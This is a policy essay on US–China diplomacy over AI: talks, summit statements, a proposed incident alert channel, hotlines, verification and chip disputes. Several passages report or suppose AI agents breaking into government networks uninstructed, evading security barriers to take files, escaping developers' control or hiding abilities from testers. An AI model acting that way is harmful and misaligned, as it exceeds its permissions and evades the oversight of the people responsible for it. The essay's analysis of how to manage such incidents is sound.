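A separate exercise should test whether intelligence agencies can find several thousand chips hidden in a cooperating country. Ten thousand chips might draw roughly 14 megawatts, but a large factory could use as much, so the agencies might well not find them. Chinese engineers would then have to repeat both trials with equipment they had inspected themselves, because Beijing would not trust a device that only Americans had examined.

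Dodge and Hochberg doubt China's intentions as well as the methods for checking limits on AI, so showing that the methods work would probably not persuade them. They might take more notice if Beijing let foreign inspectors into a major data centre and punished a Chinese company that the inspectors caught breaking the rules. American officials would have to accept the same inspections at OpenAI or Anthropic.

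A frightening accident may not make governments as willing to negotiate as many people expect. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that Cold War false alarms made governments much more open to arms control. Domestic political change may matter more. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* describes a 2026 book in which Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make agreements between adversaries possible. Such openings may not last long, so negotiators would benefit from developing and testing methods beforehand.

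## What US–China diplomacy on AI has produced

Between May 2024 and November 2026, the United States and China held two confirmed rounds of official talks on AI, endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The only source for a broader understanding on military AI, from November 2026, is one American official. The two countries have not begun to negotiate a limit on AI that inspectors could verify.

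### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials discussed AI's risks and global governance, according to CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report. The Americans also complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second session before Biden left office.

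The leaders reached a more specific understanding in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. They did not define human control, so an AI system could still, for example, assess the warning of an attack on which a president had only minutes to act. They also did not agree on a way to check compliance. The commitment required little change from Washington, which had already adopted a similar policy in 2022. But CCTV News repeated the commitment in October 2026, which suggests that Beijing still considers it valid even though the American president has changed.

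### The leaders' meetings of 2025 and May 2026

AI was a minor topic when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. Xi named it as an area for cooperation, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases (Fortune, 2025). The Chinese commitments listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) concerned matters such as fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chip companies.

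In May 2026 Trump went to Beijing, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. He and Xi Jinping agreed to build what the White House called "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). They also agreed to resume government talks on AI, but not on what the talks should achieve. The timing was awkward because a White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

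Former American officials argued that the talks would help the United States understand China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That could give Beijing a reason to reveal very little. Coe and Vaynman found a similar problem with arms inspections, which can expose more than whether a state is complying.

### Bessent and He Lifeng

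In the next round, on 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides agreed to keep talking about AI safety, despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft.

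China and the US held their first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Diplomats and national security staff had led the earlier Geneva talks, but now officials responsible for tariffs were also discussing dangerous AI systems. These officials have the leaders' attention, but they are also bargaining over many other issues.

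### Two texts from one summit

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. At the White House, he said the two countries should build on their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that they should keep talking about it. Both remarks come from a Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026).

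Each government then published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both:

| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
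| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, not only for systems that far surpass humans. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. In *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), China's foreign ministry said only that it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording. The disagreement over the name probably matters little in practice, but it shows that the White House can describe something as agreed when Beijing has not confirmed it.

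Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

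The Chinese list of results, *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), adds that the two armed forces would soon sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. The memorandum could be as important as the AI channel, because an AI failure in a military system would first look like a military incident.

### The exchange due in November

As of 5 December 2026, there is no public confirmation that the promised exchange took place. On 8 October, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She referred the question to the department in charge (*中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026)).

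On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks were still due. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the talks, but neither government has published any results on testing.

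The channel's status is also uncertain. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told CCTV News in early October that he understood it was already running. In November, Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the commitment, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second is much narrower because it would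 let a drone choose its own targets once a human had ordered the operation.

The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), does not mention military AI, so the Shenzhen understanding is weaker evidence of Chinese policy than the Lima statement, which both governments reported. In Xinhua's account, Xi calls on both countries to communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump names "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work.

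The word "involved" is also weak. CCTV News relays a CNN report that an American military analyst used a chatbot that misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. Forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer reviewed the intelligence again and found that AI had helped produce it. Humans were involved throughout, but they nearly missed the error. A useful rule would have to specify what information the human must see and how much time they must have to question it.

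The leaders also disagreed about regulation. Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi stressed human control (Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026)). Trump told the assembled leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026)). An alert channel is compatible with Trump's position because it doesn't require companies to change how they build or test models.

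### The United Nations and China's new organisation

Beijing also wants wider institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it said would help developing countries share in the technology, and by September 2026 it had set up an international AI body. That month a foreign reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the narrow channel with Washington reflected the American approach more than China's own (Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026)). The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

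In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments can exchange views. Neither can bind a state or inspect a laboratory, but they could still help the United States and China by giving them an account of AI's risks written by neither government.

Governments have gone a little further on autonomous weapons. At a UN conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they agreed to start developing international rules after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. China has said since 2018 that it supports banning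 the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covers only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, so the ban would not apply to most systems under development.

### Talks outside government

Experts from the two countries have met more regularly than officials have. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, bring together scientists including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Participants at the March 2024 meeting in Beijing proposed "red lines", including one that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had held unpublicised meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023.

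Unofficial meetings let people test ideas without committing their governments. Participants can also explain what a phrase means in their own country, which helps with terms such as AGI that translate poorly. The meetings' influence on policy is hard to establish. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told CCTV News that his side had discussed something like a "red telephone" between the two countries, and Qi Haotian has also proposed a hotline. The official channel resembles both ideas, but Cold War hotlines are so well known that officials could have thought of a hotline themselves. Drafts or memoirs showing that negotiators took a definition or procedure from an unofficial meeting would be much better evidence of influence.

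The experts' most ambitious ideas have had no visible effect. None of the published results from 2026 includes a red line on self-improving AI, the danger that worries many of the scientists most.

### What a hotline can and cannot do

A hotline is one kind of confidence-building measure, a step that makes states' behaviour easier to interpret without limiting their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up theirs, an encrypted text link, in June 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. In 1988 they also agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Unlike a hotline, advance notice explains an event before anyone has to react to it.

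An alert about AI could work in a similar way. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese government network without being told to, Beijing might reasonably assume it was an intelligence operation. A quick message naming the system and the time it escaped control could prevent retaliation. Something similar happened in Australia in June 2026, when, according to CCTV News, an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data got around a security barrier and obtained internal files from a government health institute. OpenAI apologised publicly in late September. If companies took that long to tell Washington about an intrusion into China, a fast line between the two governments would be of little use.

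The receiver must also have a reason to believe the message. Suppose American officials detect a cyber-attack by a Chinese AI system and think it equally likely to be accidental or deliberate. Beijing then says it was an accident. If Beijing would report every real accident but also claim an accident after one in five deliberate attacks, the chance that this attack was an accident rises from 50 to about 83 per cent. If it would claim an accident after every attack, the chance stays at 50 per cent. Details that the receiver can check make lying harder, and so does an early warning. A state that reports an intrusion before its rival has noticed gives up the advantage of surprise, which an attacker would want to keep. In Fearon's terms, this makes the warning a costly signal.

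A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. American strategists tend to see crisis communication as a safety measure, but Chinese officials have often worried that it makes risky American behaviour near China safer for the Americans, and they have withheld it to show displeasure. The balloon episode supports the advice in the title of the Institute for Security and Technology's essay on the September summit, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Officials who already know their counterparts may be more willing to answer their calls.

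A diplomatic channel helps with misunderstandings between governments that both want to avoid a fight, but it cannot remove their reasons for racing. It does not slow a frontier project, reveal how capable an unreleased model is, or bind a state that gains a decisive lead.

The record so far fits the institutionalist expectation that cooperation would begin where an accident would hurt both countries. Realists can explain it just as well, since neither government has given up any capability. The two explanations would predict different behavior if a commitment put a country at a disadvantage, for instance if keeping a human in a decision made its weapon slower than a rival's.

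### Helping a rival make its technology safer

Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods goes beyond warnings, because each country would help the other manage its AI systems. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) studies an earlier form of such help by comparing American decisions about whether to share nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. A state has an interest in its rival's nuclear safety because an accidental launch could destroy both. Ding argues that this interest is often not enough to make a state share the technology, and that much depends on how complex the technology is.

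Countries can share a simple technology by describing it. When American officials told the Soviet Union about their nuclear locks in the early 1960s, Soviet engineers could build their own version from the general idea, so neither side had to reveal its designs. A complex technology also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by working together and cannot fully write down. To share it, experts need to visit each other's facilities and discuss sensitive details, which requires trust built over years. American and Russian weapons laboratories developed such ties in the 1990s as they worked to secure nuclear material. A smaller programme with Chinese laboratories ended late in that decade, amid American accusations of espionage.

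By this argument, an AI alert channel should be much easier to create than serious technical cooperation, because an alert transfers no know-how. Publishing a list of dangerous abilities to test for is also fairly simple. Teaching a rival to detect when a model is hiding an ability, or to contain an agent that can find its own way around barriers, would probably require engineers to work side by side, and they might have to examine real models. A method for controlling agents could also make those agents more useful to an army.

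By this standard, the two countries have agreed only to the easy steps. That fits Ding's theory but is not strong evidence for it, since any two distrustful governments would start there. A better test would be which testing methods they share. If they exchanged complex ones quickly, without lasting contact between their laboratories, Ding's account would need revising for AI. American policy is moving away from such contact. Officials accuse Chinese developers of theft and want to stop them from using American models and chips, so an engineer in either country who proposed a joint project would invite suspicion.

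### Do chip disputes get in the way?

Washington tightened its rules on chips and remote computing three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The leaders still met and discussed AI safety, and Bessent said afterwards that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). It is not known whether the new rules delayed the promised technical exchange.

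A serious quarrel is a greater worry. China cut off several military and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and it suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 because of American arms sales to the island. Beijing could likewise suspend AI talks held within trade consultations in response to an export control, or Washington could suspend them in response to a restriction on rare earths.

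Linking safety to other subjects could also help in theory, because a government may accept a safety commitment it dislikes in return for something it wants. At present, the United States has little to gain by offering chips. Beijing has held back most purchases of the Nvidia chips that Washington already allows, so permission to buy more would be worth little unless it covered the most powerful ones, and offering those would defeat the purpose of the export controls. A later president could also withdraw the offer after China had shared knowledge about its own systems that it could not take back.

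American officials add to the difficulty by using safety as an argument for staying ahead. Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber-attacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. He may be right, but his argument gives Chinese negotiators reason to suspect that safety rules are another way to hold China back. It would be sensible to give the incident channel its own staff and keep it open whatever happens in trade talks. The planned exchange on testing is harder to separate from those talks, since it would cover some of what export controls exist to protect.

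### Signs that the channel matters

The next opportunity to say more is the meeting between Trump and Xi planned for mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The two governments would show that the channel exists in practice if they defined what counts as an incident, named offices on both sides and scheduled test messages. A signed memorandum between their armed forces covering AI system failures would also show this.

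How the two governments behave in a real incident would be stronger evidence. One would have to report something embarrassing, such as an AI agent escaping from a leading national company, before the other discovered it. The other would have to respond differently because of the report, for example by postponing retaliation while it checked the details. If the channel stayed open during a crisis over Taiwan or after a major new export control, that would show that both governments valued it even when relations were poor. Both have an incentive to keep such exchanges secret, so outsiders may learn about a success only years later.

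Failure might be easier to see. The channel would prove largely ceremonial if a cross-border AI incident became public and neither government had used it, or if officials used it mainly to make accusations. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December are an ambiguous early case. There is no public sign that Washington first warned Beijing about them through the channel, but officials may not consider a discovery to be an incident, and an intelligence agency might also prefer that a rival learn of such flaws late. A rule covering such discoveries would require each government to give up a possible advantage, which no commitment so far has done.
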